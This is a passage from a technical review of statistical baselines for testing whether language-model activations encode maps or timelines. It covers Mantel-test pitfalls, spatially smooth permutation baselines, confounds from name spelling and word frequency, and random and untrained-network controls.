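For the six towns, the correlation between income differences and road distances is 0.93. Controlling for road distance lowers the correlation between rainfall and income differences from 0.83 to 0.61. Much of the remaining correlation comes from the stretch between C and D, where rainfall and income both drop sharply. Pairs of towns on opposite sides of that stretch tend to differ more in both properties than a linear fit to road distance predicts, and pairs on the same side tend to differ less.

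Real properties vary in similarly irregular ways, and a straight line captures little of that variation. Guillot and Rousset found that the residuals from the linear fit were almost as spatially structured as the original values. Shuffling destroys that structure too, so the partial Mantel test has the same flaw as the simple one. They tried four versions of the shuffling procedure and got indistinguishable results. The partial test worked only when the spatial pattern was a linear trend, such as temperature falling steadily with distance from the sea.

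The average partial correlation was just 0.005 in the conditions where the test did worst. The unrelated properties were about as likely to have a negative correlation as a positive one, but their correlations varied much more than those from shuffling. Average correlations alone don't reveal this problem, and one earlier defence of the partial test reported only averages.

### What its defenders still accept

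In 2010, Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin wrote that Mantel tests have correct false-positive rates even for spatially structured data. Guillot and Rousset replied that the simulations behind this claim had no autocorrelation, or had it only at a scale much smaller than the study area.

Legendre, Fortin and Borcard (2015), in *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?*, argue more narrowly that the Mantel test should be kept for questions that are only about distances, because it compares distances and not the underlying variables. They recommend analysing the original measurements directly when a question can be put in terms of them. They also object to using the test to detect spatial structure, mainly because another method detected that structure more often in all their simulations. They agree that regressing on geographic distance does not remove spatial structure.

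By this standard, the Mantel test is appropriate for testing whether distances between activations match distances on the globe, because that question is about distances. Testing whether a model's activations contain information about location calls for a probe instead, since researchers have both the activations and the coordinates and a probe uses them directly.

A modest correlation between distances can come from a fairly strong relationship between the underlying measurements. Quilodrán and colleagues simulated two measurements with a correlation of 0.5 for 50 objects and converted both to distances. The average correlation between the distances was only 0.16. A starting correlation of −0.5 also became positive, at 0.15, because a distance does not record which of two values is larger.

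### Baselines that keep the smoothness

A fairer baseline has to break the link between the two matrices without making either of them less smooth. Crabot and colleagues do this with Moran spectral randomization, a method that Helene Wagner and Stéphane Dray introduced in 2015. For one property it works as follows:

1. Decide which places count as neighbours, and record this in a matrix *W*.
2. Centre the rows and columns of *W* and compute its eigenvectors. Each is a pattern over the places, ranging from broad trends across the whole map to sharp alternation between neighbours.
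3. Correlate the property with every pattern. The squares of these correlations add up to 1 and give each pattern's share of the property's variance.
4. Build an artificial property from the same patterns, keeping each share but choosing the signs at random. Its Moran's *I* is the same as the original's.
5. Compute the distances for the artificial property and correlate them with the other matrix.
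6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, and calculate *p* as in an ordinary permutation test.

The average of the artificial correlations estimates how much correlation smoothness alone produces. Crabot and colleagues subtract it from the observed value.

In their simulations, with 225 sites and five properties in each table, false positives stayed close to 5% at every level of autocorrelation, and the method detected real relationships about as often as the ordinary test. With the wrong choice of neighbours (*W*), false positives rose to 11.5%, but picking the best of five candidates brought them back to 4.9%.

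These simulations compared two properties with each other, not a property with geographic distance. Using the method to look for a map would be a different test, because the artificial activations would keep much of the spatial structure that made the original correlation high. If the real activations had a higher correlation than the artificial ones, that would show that they match the globe better than other equally smooth patterns do. This is closer to what people mean by a map, but it is unclear how often the method would detect a real one.

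Inflation, technology and political vocabulary also change gradually, so activations for neighbouring years can be alike even if the model has no timeline. Guillot and Rousset note that any form of autocorrelation causes the same problem, and mention shift permutations for data on a regular grid. Consecutive years form such a grid, so dates allow a simpler method. An investigator can slide the whole series of activations along by 1 year, then 2, and so on, wrapping the end round to the start. This preserves the order of the series except at the join. A century allows only 100 positions, so *p* cannot be lower than 0.01.

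Places can also be shuffled only within their region, as with the Croatian and Serbian cities. Suppose A, B and C form one region and D, E and F another. The rainfall values can then be shuffled in 6 × 6 = 36 ways, and their correlation with road distance averages 0.50. Eight of the 36 orders give a correlation at least as high as the true order does, so *p* rises from 0.022 to 0.22. With so few orders, and with D and F tied, the lowest possible *p* is 0.056. Most of the 0.72 correlation therefore comes from the contrast between a wet region and a dry one. With more towns, a steady rainfall gradient inside each region could still produce a low *p*, because the test assumes that towns within a region are interchangeable.

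Block shuffles divide the map into blocks and move each block as a whole, so neighbours within a block stay together and only the large-scale arrangement changes. A related method, the block bootstrap, draws whole blocks at random with replacement to estimate how uncertain a correlation is. Drawing individual places instead would understate the uncertainty, because neighbouring places carry some of the same information.

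Quilodrán and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for those who keep the ordinary test. If the test gives eight times as many false positives as it should at a given smoothness, the investigator divides 0.05 by eight and requires *p* below about 0.006. This controls the false positive rate but gives no baseline for the size of the correlation.

### Solar farms seen from satellites

In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied several of these precautions to networks that turn satellite data into vectors. They chose 284 European solar farms because solar panels look much the same everywhere, and compared cosine distances between the farms' vectors with distances on the ground. As a control, they ran the same analysis on unprocessed Sentinel-2 satellite values, using either the pixel at the centre of each farm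 or a patch of nine pixels.

| Input | Numbers per farm | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 0.751 | 0.664 to 0.808 |
| Tessera v1.1 | 128 | 0.424 | 0.344 to 0.514 |
| Tessera v1 | 128 | 0.386 | 0.308 to 0.492 |
| Sentinel-2, one pixel | 13 | 0.294 | 0.179 to 0.443 |
| Sentinel-2, nine pixels | 117 | 0.288 | 0.178 to 0.396 |

The intervals come from a block bootstrap because the 40,186 pairs of farms are far from independent. For the *p*-values, Zhang and colleagues moved whole blocks of farms 999 times, which makes 0.001 the smallest possible *p*. They report this value for both Tessera v1 and AlphaEarth, although one correlation is nearly twice the other.

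The pixel controls are much more informative. Thirteen raw measurements reach 0.29 without any trained network, presumably because light, soil and vegetation vary gradually across Europe. Tessera v1's 0.386 is a modest gain over that baseline, and its interval overlaps those of both controls. AlphaEarth's interval lies entirely above both controls' intervals.

Even AlphaEarth's result may partly depend on coarse groups, because 231 of the 284 farms are in Spain. About a third of the pairs cross a national border, and a network that only separated Spanish landscapes from northern European ones would get many of those pairs right. Zhang and colleagues warn that their success in predicting locations may partly reflect country-specific patterns.

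For city names, the counterpart of the raw pixels would be a table of each city's rainfall, temperature, average income and main language. The baseline would be the correlation between distances between rows of that table and distances between the same cities on the globe. A model that beat it would have to encode something geographic beyond those four properties, though this could be another smoothly varying property missing from the table.

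## Similar names and word frequency

A town's name often gives a clue to where the town is. Fize, Moncla and Martins (2021) note in *Deep Learning for Toponym Resolution* that almost all French places with names ending in *-ac* are in the south-west, and that many place names in Brittany begin with *tre-*, which means a populated place in the local language. In *An empirical study on the names of points of interest*, Hu and Janowicz (2018) give the American examples of Wauwatosa in Wisconsin, Wawatasso in Minnesota and Wahwahtaysee in Michigan.

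The blog post *Modeling Swiss Toponyms with NLP* tests the suspicion that names in *-ikon* cluster around Zürich and names in *-igen* further west, using a small network trained on about 33,500 Swiss place names. For the invented name Zwinglikon, the network favoured the area between Schaffhausen, St. Gallen and Zürich. It put Zwingligen, also invented, closer to Bern.

A language model could have similar activations for neighbouring towns just because their names look alike, even if it had learned nothing about either town.

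### How shared tokens make vectors alike

The simplest way for similar names to have similar vectors is to share tokens. Suppose two names have *m* tokens each and share *k* of them, and that the vectors of different tokens have equal length and are at right angles. If an investigator averages the token vectors of each name, the cosine similarity between the two averages is *k*/*m*. Two three-token names that share only their last token then have a similarity of 1/3, compared with 0 for names that share no tokens.

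Keeping only the last token, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, strengthens the effect. In BERT, the last token's vector is initially the same for every name that ends in the token *tadt*, such as Ingolstadt, and it differs between towns only in later layers.

Barenholtz measured how well a probe can predict location from token vectors before the model processes them. For Llama-2-7B, the vector of the name's last token gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, and averaging the vectors of all the tokens raised this to 0.53 and 0.60. The best layer reached 0.88 for both, so the unprocessed vector of the last token alone gave more than half of the best R².

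Training adjusts these starting vectors, so they contain more than spelling. A token that occurs mostly in German names can end up with a vector that reflects German text. The vectors also contain information about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the token vectors of RoBERTa and GPT-2 hold enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly. Different tokens with similar letters may therefore have related vectors. An untrained network, covered in the next section, has the same shared tokens but nothing that training added.

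### Shops and restaurants in seven American cities

Hu and Janowicz tested whether business names become less alike with distance, using 112,071 businesses listed on Yelp. The businesses were in the metropolitan areas of Phoenix, Las Vegas, Charlotte, Cleveland, Pittsburgh, Madison and Urbana-Champaign, which form 21 pairs.

They measured similarity between areas in two ways. First, they counted how often each word occurs in each area's business names and took the cosine similarity between the counts. Second, they used word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, to learn a 300-number vector for each area by predicting which words its business names contain. With this method, *kiku* and *sakana* can count as related because both occur alongside *sushi*.

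| | Word counts | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with distance | −0.612 | −0.963 |
| Spearman correlation with distance | −0.626 | −0.917 |
| Slope of log similarity on log distance | −0.050 | −0.090 |
| R² of that fit | 0.434 | 0.828 |

The correlations are negative because they compare distance with similarity rather than dissimilarity. A slope of −0.090 means similarity falls by about 6% each time the distance doubles, compared with about 3% for word counts.

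A correlation of −0.963 is easy to reach with these seven areas, even without a precise map. Phoenix and Las Vegas are in the West, and the other five are at least 2,200 km from either of them. Setting the distance between areas to 0 within each group and 1 across groups gives a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the real distances, calculated from the cities' coordinates. Hu and Janowicz point out that their data fall into two clusters. Their *p*-values also assume that the 21 pairs are independent, although the pairs come from only seven areas.

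The averages also pool about 16,000 names per area. Two individual names give much less information about how far apart two places are. The study shows that names can contain geographic information, but its correlations are not a baseline for a list of single city names.

### Guessing a location from spelling alone

A more direct test is to predict where a place is from the letters of its name. Adams and McKenzie (2018), in *Crowdsourcing the Character of a Place*, trained a network on names from GeoNames, a public database of over 11 million places. The network took each name as input in the form of the bytes that encode its characters. It picked the right country out of 39 for 70.2% of the names, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The best method based on whole words reached 50.7%, so much of the information is in parts of words.

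For 98 regions such as American states, the network's accuracy dropped to 29.3%, compared with about 1% for guessing. Spelling predicts the country better than the region within it. Some of the accuracy probably comes from differences in writing system, since GeoNames lists names in many languages and scripts. A list of English names would not have those differences.

Dalvean (2023), in *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names*, avoided this by converting all names to the 26 plain letters. He described each name by 263 features, mostly which letters stand in the first four and last four positions. He then trained ten classifiers, each to separate 18,799 English names from those of one other country. (One of the ten "countries" was Ancient Rome.)

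The classifier's average accuracy was 92%, but the samples were unequal. Its accuracy between English and Scottish names was 82%, the same as answering "England" every time. It could still partly distinguish the two groups, since it recognised 65% of the Scottish names and 86% of the English ones.

Dalvean's results also show that similarity in spelling doesn't always match distance. By his measure, English names resemble Scottish names most, but they resemble French, Dutch, German and Swedish names more than Welsh ones. Wales borders England, but few Anglo-Saxons settled there. A matrix of name distances would therefore put Wales farther from England than Sweden is.

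Spelling also gives only rough positions. Bhugol, a system by Sharma and colleagues, locates places missing from the usual databases. It looks for clusters of known places that share a beginning or ending with the unknown name, or that appear with it in the news. The average errors of even its best version often exceed 100 km, according to *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2026).

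*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) uses sequences of one to four letters from people's names as a simple baseline for predicting nationality. The same features could show how well the names of historical figures predict their birthplaces or the centuries they lived in.

### The name-distance matrix

The baseline needs only the list of names and the coordinates:

1. For each pair of names, compute the edit distance, which is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Divide it by the length of the longer name.
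2. Correlate this matrix with the real distances. The result is the distance correlation that spelling reaches on its own.
3. Correlate the activation distances with both matrices.
4. Predict the real distances from the name distances alone, then from name and activation distances together, and compare the two values of R².

An alternative to edit distance is the share of three-letter sequences or tokens that two names have in common. Tokens are closer to what the model receives, but using them makes the matrix depend on the tokenizer.

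Here is the first step for three French towns with names ending in *-ac* and two with names starting with *tre-*, ignoring accents. Real distances are rounded to the nearest 10 km.

| Pair | Edits | Name distance | Real distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognac–Bergerac | 5 | 0.63 | 110 |
| Cognac–Aurillac | 6 | 0.75 | 230 |
| Bergerac–Aurillac | 5 | 0.63 | 150 |
| Tréguier–Trégunc | 3 | 0.38 | 110 |
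| Cognac–Tréguier | 7 | 0.88 | 410 |
| Cognac–Trégunc | 5 | 0.71 | 360 |
| Bergerac–Tréguier | 7 | 0.88 | 520 |
| Bergerac–Trégunc | 6 | 0.75 | 470 |
| Aurillac–Tréguier | 8 | 1.00 | 610 |
| Aurillac–Trégunc | 6 | 0.75 | 580 |

The Pearson correlation between name distance and real distance is 0.80 in this hand-picked case. A list of thousands of cities would give a much lower value, because most pairs of names have hardly anything in common. But the correlation could be close to 0.80 in a study of towns in one or two language areas.

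Suppose the activation distances for these towns had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. How much that adds depends on how closely the activations follow the names. With *a* for activations, *n* for names and *m* for the map, the R² from both predictors together is

*R*² = (*r*ₐₘ² + *r*ₙₘ² − 2*r*ₐₘ*r*ₙₘ*r*ₐₙ) / (1 − *r*ₐₙ²)

Name distances alone explain 0.80², or 0.64, of the variance in world distances. If activation distances have a correlation of 0.90 with name distances, adding them raises the variance explained to 0.73, a gain of 0.09. If that correlation is only 0.50, adding them raises it to 0.91, a gain of 0.27. The same correlation of 0.85 between activation distances and world distances is therefore much better evidence in the second case.

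Like the partial Mantel test, a significance test for the gain can produce too many false positives, because spelling and activations can both vary smoothly over space. The size of the gain is more informative than its *p*-value, though even a large gain could be due to country or climate.

Name distances between years written in digits can also be measured by counting the digits that differ. Among the years 1900 to 1999, two years in the same decade differ in only one digit, but so do 1907 and 1997, which are 90 years apart. The number of differing digits has a correlation of 0.27 with the number of years between them. A matrix that records only whether two years share a decade has a correlation of 0.40. A model that processes a year as separate digits could produce such correlations without representing a timeline.

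### What frequency does to vectors

English text mentions some countries far more often than others. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, estimated how often each country's name occurs in BERT's training data and found that this frequency had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of the country's economy. Rich countries tend to be near other rich countries, so countries that are close together tend to have names that occur about equally often.

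They then found that the frequency of a country's name accounted for 38% of the variance in the number of tokens BERT splits it into. Names that BERT keeps as a single token occur about 75,000 times on average, and names of four or more tokens, such as *Eswatini*, about 4,300 times.

The number of tokens in a name affects the length of its vector. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each name, the correlation between the number of tokens and the average length was −0.92. This is mostly a result of the averaging. The average of *m* unrelated vectors of equal length is 1/√*m* as long as each of them, so a four-token name gets a vector half as long as a one-token name does. When they used only the first token, the correlation changed sign, to 0.22.

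Frequency also changes the directions of the vectors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the vector for France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the vectors for 21 other countries, while the vector for Haiti was that similar to 59. Among single-token names, the least frequent tenth had an average similarity of 0.610 to one another, compared with 0.582 for the most frequent tenth. The effect is reliable but small. Frequency accounted for 8% of the variance in a country's average similarity to the others, and for 9% when the names appeared in identical sentences.

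Later work has found frequency effects in newer models, though not always in the same direction. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, after 20 billion tokens of training. In the version with separate vectors for reading and predicting words, the reading vectors had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0 at all frequencies. In the version that uses the same vectors for both, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell.

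Cosine distance removes differences in vector length but not the other effects of word frequency. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, tracked the token vectors of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B through training, using a rank-based distance that ignores length. The match with human judgements of word similarity settled at around 15% of training, but words of similar frequency rank kept moving closer together after that.

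### The frequency-difference matrix

If *f*ₖ is the number of times place *k* occurs in the training text, the frequency distance between places *k* and *l* is

*F*ₖₗ = |log *f*ₖ − log *f*ₗ|

The logarithm keeps a few very common names from dominating the matrix. Few developers publish word frequencies for their training data, so the counts usually have to be estimated. Zhou and colleagues used Wikipedia and a collection of books. Names that are also ordinary words, such as Nice and Reading, need separate treatment.

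Whether this matrix matches the map depends on where the frequently mentioned places are. Suppose two countries each have a capital and a village 100 km apart, and every place in one country is roughly 1,000 km from every place in the other. If English text mentions each place in one country 100,000 times and each place in the other 100 times, *F* is 0 within countries and 3 between them (with base-10 logarithms). Its correlation with real distance is about 1.

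If instead both capitals occur 100,000 times and both villages 100 times, the correlation is −0.5. Each village is now far from its own capital in frequency but at distance 0 from the village in the other country.

Frequency distances are therefore most likely to match map distances for lists of countries, or for cities spread over a well-covered region and a neglected one. In a list that mixes famous and obscure places in every region, frequency may instead hide a correlation between the activations and the map. Suppose the activations have a correlation of 0.3 with the map and 0.5 with frequency distance, and frequency distance has a correlation of −0.5 with the map, as in the second example. Controlling for frequency then raises the activations' correlation with the map from 0.3 to 0.73.

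The first problem is more likely to affect dates. If text mentions years steadily less often the further back they are, *F* will closely follow the calendar.

*F* also misses part of the distortion. Zhou and colleagues found that rare names are more alike than famous ones, but *F* puts a pair of rare names and a pair of famous names both at distance 0. Capturing this difference takes a second matrix with entries log *f*ₖ + log *f*ₗ. According to *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), BERT also separates the names of North American and European countries more than those of South American or African ones. European countries are close together on the globe, so spreading their vectors apart would lower the distance correlation.

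The rest of the procedure is the same as for names, and an investigator can include both name similarity and word frequency in one regression. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, a study of word meanings, provides a precedent by comparing its models' distances with matrices for word frequency, word length and similarity of spelling.

### Whether these controls remove too much

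These controls arguably remove some real geographical knowledge. Names ending in *-by* are common in parts of England because Scandinavians settled there. Someone who doesn't know Grimsby but guesses from its name that it is in the east or north of England is using knowledge of geography. If a model does the same, subtracting everything correlated with spelling removes that knowledge as if it were an artefact.

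Frequency raises a similar problem, since models learn more about places that appear more often in their training text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that the open models OLMo and GPT-J formed a simple linear representation of a fact only when its subject and object had appeared together often enough in the training data. Holding frequency constant may therefore also remove differences in how much a model has learned about each place.

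Barenholtz ran into a severe version of this problem when removing country membership from the activations. For Llama-2-7B, this removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations, but it reduced the probe's R² for latitude and longitude to 0.01 or less. A new probe trained on what remained still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23 before the removal. The R² alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the activations held no geographic information beyond country.

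The objection is a good reason not to treat the adjusted figure as the true one. With the French towns, activation distances alone gave an R² of 0.72 (0.85²). Adding them to a regression on name distances raised R² by 0.09 when the two were closely related. Either could explain the remaining 0.63, and regression can't determine which one does. Reporting both 0.72 and 0.09 shows this uncertainty.

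A better choice of places can reduce the effect of similar names. Barenholtz recommends items whose names suggest the wrong location, and emigrants created many of these by reusing names from home. Srinivasagan and Georges give Paris as an example of a shared name. If a list included both places that share each name, with enough context to show which is meant, similar names would often belong to distant places. Spelling would then lower the distance correlation, so a high value would have to come from something else.

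Invented names allow the opposite test, because a model cannot have read anything about a place called Zwinglikon. Any location that a probe finds in the model's activations for that name must come from the spelling.

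## Random projections and untrained networks

A language model with random weights has never processed a sentence about Bergerac or Aurillac. Any match between its activations and the map must come from the names, or from how the network processes them. Researchers call such a network a random baseline, but they use the same phrase for two simpler baselines that give very different values:

| Baseline | What is random | What it preserves | Expected distance correlation |
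|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Each item's vector | Nothing | 0 |
| Random projection | The matrix that transforms the inputs | Distances between the inputs | About the same as for the inputs |
| Untrained network | All the weights | Shared tokens, name length, token position | Depends on the names |

### A random vector for each city

Suppose an investigator ignores the names and gives each city a vector of *d* independent numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. In each coordinate, the difference between two cities has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Over all *d* coordinates, the squared distance has mean 2*d* and standard deviation √(8*d*). The relative spread is therefore

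√(8*d*) / 2*d* = √(2/*d*)

For the smallest Llama-2 model, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, this is 2.2%. The cities' vectors are all almost equally far apart and almost at right angles to each other. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives an average absolute cosine of 0.020 for random directions in 1,600 dimensions, which is about one degree from a right angle.

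The correlation averages zero because every vector is equally likely to go to any city, as with shuffled labels. Nearly equal distances would not be enough to make it zero, because a correlation rescales even tiny differences. The correlation still varies from draw to draw. About half the variance in the Euclidean distances comes from some vectors being longer than others, which counts as remoteness in the variance formula for shuffled labels. If remoteness also accounts for half the variance in distances on the globe, the correlation's standard deviation with 50 cities is about 0.07. With cosine distance, which ignores length, it is only about 0.03.

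Whitaker, Newman-Griffis and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of geometric properties of word embeddings on task performance*, used one random vector per word as a baseline for static word vectors. They point out that tests which compare these vectors directly have no information about the words. For a distance correlation, this baseline adds nothing to shuffling the labels, and shuffling also keeps the real activations. Random vectors are a stronger baseline when a trained system takes them as input, because the system can learn what each word's vector stands for, which a probe can't do for places it wasn't trained on.

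### Projecting informative inputs

A random projection multiplies every input vector by the same random matrix. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a linear map can greatly reduce the number of dimensions while nearly preserving all the distances. In a later version with explicit constants, the theorem covers any *n* points and any error ε between 0 and 1. Some linear map into *k* dimensions multiplies every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

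*k* ≥ 4 ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The proof shows that a randomly drawn matrix can succeed. The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. For 1,000 cities projected into 4,096 dimensions, ε is about 0.12. That is the limit for the worst of the 499,500 pairs, and the typical error is much smaller.

A small example shows why this works. Four invented towns lie along a road at intervals of 100 km, and the table gives the number of times each town's name occurs near four words:

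| Town | *harbour* | *fishing* | *vineyard* | *monastery* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The Euclidean distances between these rows have a correlation of 0.95 with the road distances. The difference between A and D is (7, 6, −5, −5), and its squared length is 49 + 36 + 25 + 25 = 135.

We can replace each town's four counts with a single number by adding or subtracting each count according to a coin toss, using the same tosses for every town. With the signs +, +, −, −, the difference between A and D becomes 7 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 23, and its square is 529. With +, −, +, −, the difference is 7 − 6 − 5 + 5 = 1, and its square is 1. Neither square is near the original squared distance of 135, but the average over all 16 sign patterns is exactly 135, because cross terms such as 2 × 7 × 6 are positive as often as negative.

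A projection to 4,096 numbers repeats this with 4,096 independent sets of tosses. The average of the squares typically lies within about 2% of 135, and the correlation with road distance typically changes by less than 0.01. Because the matrix is random, the whole correlation comes from the counts.

Giving each city its own random vector is a special case of random projection, equivalent to projecting a list for each city that has a 1 for that city and a 0 for every other. These lists are all equally far apart, and the projection preserves that too.

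Comparing a trained layer with a random projection of the same inputs tests whether the learned weights add anything, not whether the inputs were informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests random orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) as a baseline for some purposes, but these leave every distance unchanged, so they cannot serve as a baseline for a distance correlation.

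Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used an untrained network to argue that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps should not surprise anyone. They took places from the same data set, keeping only those in countries ranked in FIFA's football top ten. For each place, they gave the network the country, a noisy latitude and longitude, and many irrelevant random numbers. A probe on the activations recovered a rough world map.

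This network was untrained, but its inputs already contained the locations. The noise had a spread of at most five degrees, which is small compared with the distance from Argentina to France. The experiment shows that random weights preserve location when the input contains it. Llama-2 receives only a name, so the experiment doesn't show what an untrained language model would do. Altmeyer and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that Llama-2's training text probably contained coordinates or closely related features. That may be true, but a network's activations for a name can reflect that information only after the network has learned from the text.

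The closest published test on place names also uses a random projection, with some nonlinear steps added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained token vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised the rest of the network 100 times. A probe for location reached an R² of about 0.45 on the token vectors, averaged over each name, and about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. That doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in R², because the standard deviation only reflects how much the 100 random networks differed from one another.

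Larger models have wider vectors, which might help a probe regardless of what they encode. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested this by concatenating each vector with a copy of itself. Probes did slightly worse on the doubled vectors in every model tested. Copying has no effect on a distance correlation, since it multiplies every Euclidean distance by √2 and leaves cosines unchanged.

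### From a name to an untrained activation

A fully untrained network has random token vectors and random layers. But it uses the trained model's tokenizer, so the number of tokens in a name still gives some information about how famous the place is.

An untrained model gives each token its own random vector. These vectors are nearly at right angles, so two names have similar vectors to the extent that they share tokens, as names within a region often do. Suppose the tokenizer splits the five French towns from the previous section as *Cogn-ac*, *Berger-ac*, *Aurill-ac*, *Tré-guier* and *Tré-gunc*. If the investigator averages each name's token vectors, towns that share a token are at a cosine distance of about 0.5, and the others are at about 1. The correlation with the real distances is 0.91. If the investigator keeps only the last token, the three towns in *-ac* have identical vectors,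 Tréguier and Trégunc are at a distance of about 1, and the correlation is 0.68. These towns are hand-picked, and a list of names from all over the world would give far lower correlations.

Name length matters too, because averaging token vectors produces a shorter vector for a name with more tokens. If each token's vector has length 1, two one-token names are 1.41 apart and two four-token names are 0.71 apart. Suppose half the places on a long list lie in one small region and have one-token names, while the other half lie in a distant small region and have four-token names. Even if no two names share a token, the Euclidean distances between the name vectors have a correlation of about 0.11 with the real distances. With cosine distance, the expected correlation is zero.

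GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position in the text, and these vectors are random before training. Two names that start at the same position therefore get the same position vector at their last token only if they have the same number of tokens.

Attention in each layer mixes earlier tokens into later ones, and when the random weights are small, it averages them almost evenly. The activation at the last token of *Tréguier* therefore includes some of *Tré*, which should make it more like the activation at the last token of *Trégunc* and move the correlation from 0.68 towards 0.91.

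The rest of each layer multiplies the vectors by random matrices, which roughly preserve distances, and applies a nonlinear function. In GPT-2 this function is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Its output is positive on average, so every token's vector gains a similar component. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues explain in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) that this component accumulates when a researcher sums a sentence's vectors, so an untrained network encodes the sentence's length.

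### What untrained networks have scored

Some of the most discussed scores for untrained networks before 2025 came from neuroscience. Several studies found that untrained language models predicted readers' brain activity better than chance, and some researchers speculated that the architecture itself was brain-like. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, a 2022 study, found that training consistently raised the scores of GPT-2, BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network.

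Feghhi and colleagues traced the untrained scores to two simple properties of the input, sentence length and sentence position. They used GPT2-XL with ten different sets of random weights and brain scans from two experiments in which people read short passages. The length of each sentence and its position in the passage predicted the scans better on average than any combination of features that included the network. Adding the network significantly improved the prediction for fewer than 2% of the scanned locations, and for none after correction for multiple tests.

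*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for film reviews. Probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only at the middle layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of it is already available from the tokens and remains after passing through random layers.

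An untrained network may have no signal to detect when items share no tokens. *Perturbation* (2026) measured how strongly effects transferred from one item to another in seven untrained copies of RoBERTa-large. Among items without shared tokens, the seven copies showed no consistent pattern (*p* = 0.72).

A linear probe can recover some information about location from an untrained network's activations if the network's inputs contain that information. Beckmann and colleagues studied a network with the architecture of GPT2-XL, trained on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a series of turns. They averaged the activations over many rides through each intersection and fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude. On held-out intersections, the probe reached an R² of 0.988 for both coordinates with the trained network. With random weights in the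 same architecture, it reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

The averaging probably explains much of the untrained score. Rides through neighbouring intersections tend to have nearby starts and destinations. If an untrained network's activations contain random vectors for these starts and destinations, averaging over rides amounts to a random projection of how often each one occurs with each intersection. The same could happen with city names unless each name is presented alone. Hofmann and colleagues averaged each city's vectors over its occurrences in tweets, so even an untrained network's averages would reflect some of the surrounding words.

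The taxi network also shows that a probe score can differ greatly from a comparison of distances. Beckmann and colleagues compared pairs of intersections that allow the same turns. At a later layer of the trained network, the average cosine similarity was 0.290 for the closest fifth of pairs on the map and 0.213 for the farthest fifth, a much weaker relationship than the probe's R² of 0.988 might suggest.

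For dates, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses an untrained OLMo2-7B as a control. The paper looks for a part of the activations that controls the tense of a sentence, and swaps that part between prompts with different years. In the untrained network, the swap had the predicted effect in 0% of cases at layer 8. But an untrained network can't choose the right tense, so it would fail this test even if neighbouring years had similar vectors.

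### The test that is missing

There seems to be no published distance correlation, or even a probe score, for a fully untrained language model on place names or dates.

Spelling gives a rough idea of what a probe might achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the targets in Gurnee and Tegmark's data sets from counts of sequences of two to four characters, without any language model:

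| Data set | R² from spelling | R² from Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 |

A probe on an untrained network could use some of the same information, because it can learn from the training examples which tokens are common in which places. In New York, that might be enough to match Llama-2-7B. A distance correlation would benefit less, because it has no fitted parameters and shared tokens can only make names more alike.

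The missing test would be cheap:

1. Keep the trained model's architecture and tokenizer, and draw all its weights at random, including the token vectors. Pythia's developers have published the weights from before training began.
2. Process the same names as for the trained model, with the same prompt, choice of token and layers.
3. Compute the distance correlation at every layer.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random weights, and report the average and the spread.
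5. Do the same with trained token vectors and random layers, to separate what the model learned about tokens from what its layers add.

For dates, the baseline would depend heavily on the tokenizer. If each year is a single token, the years start with unrelated vectors and the expected correlation is zero. If the tokenizer splits years into digits, averaging the digit vectors gives 1907 and 1970 the same vector before the first layer. Using only the last digit's vector gives a correlation of −0.04 for the years 1900 to 1999, because two years with the same last digit are at least ten years apart.

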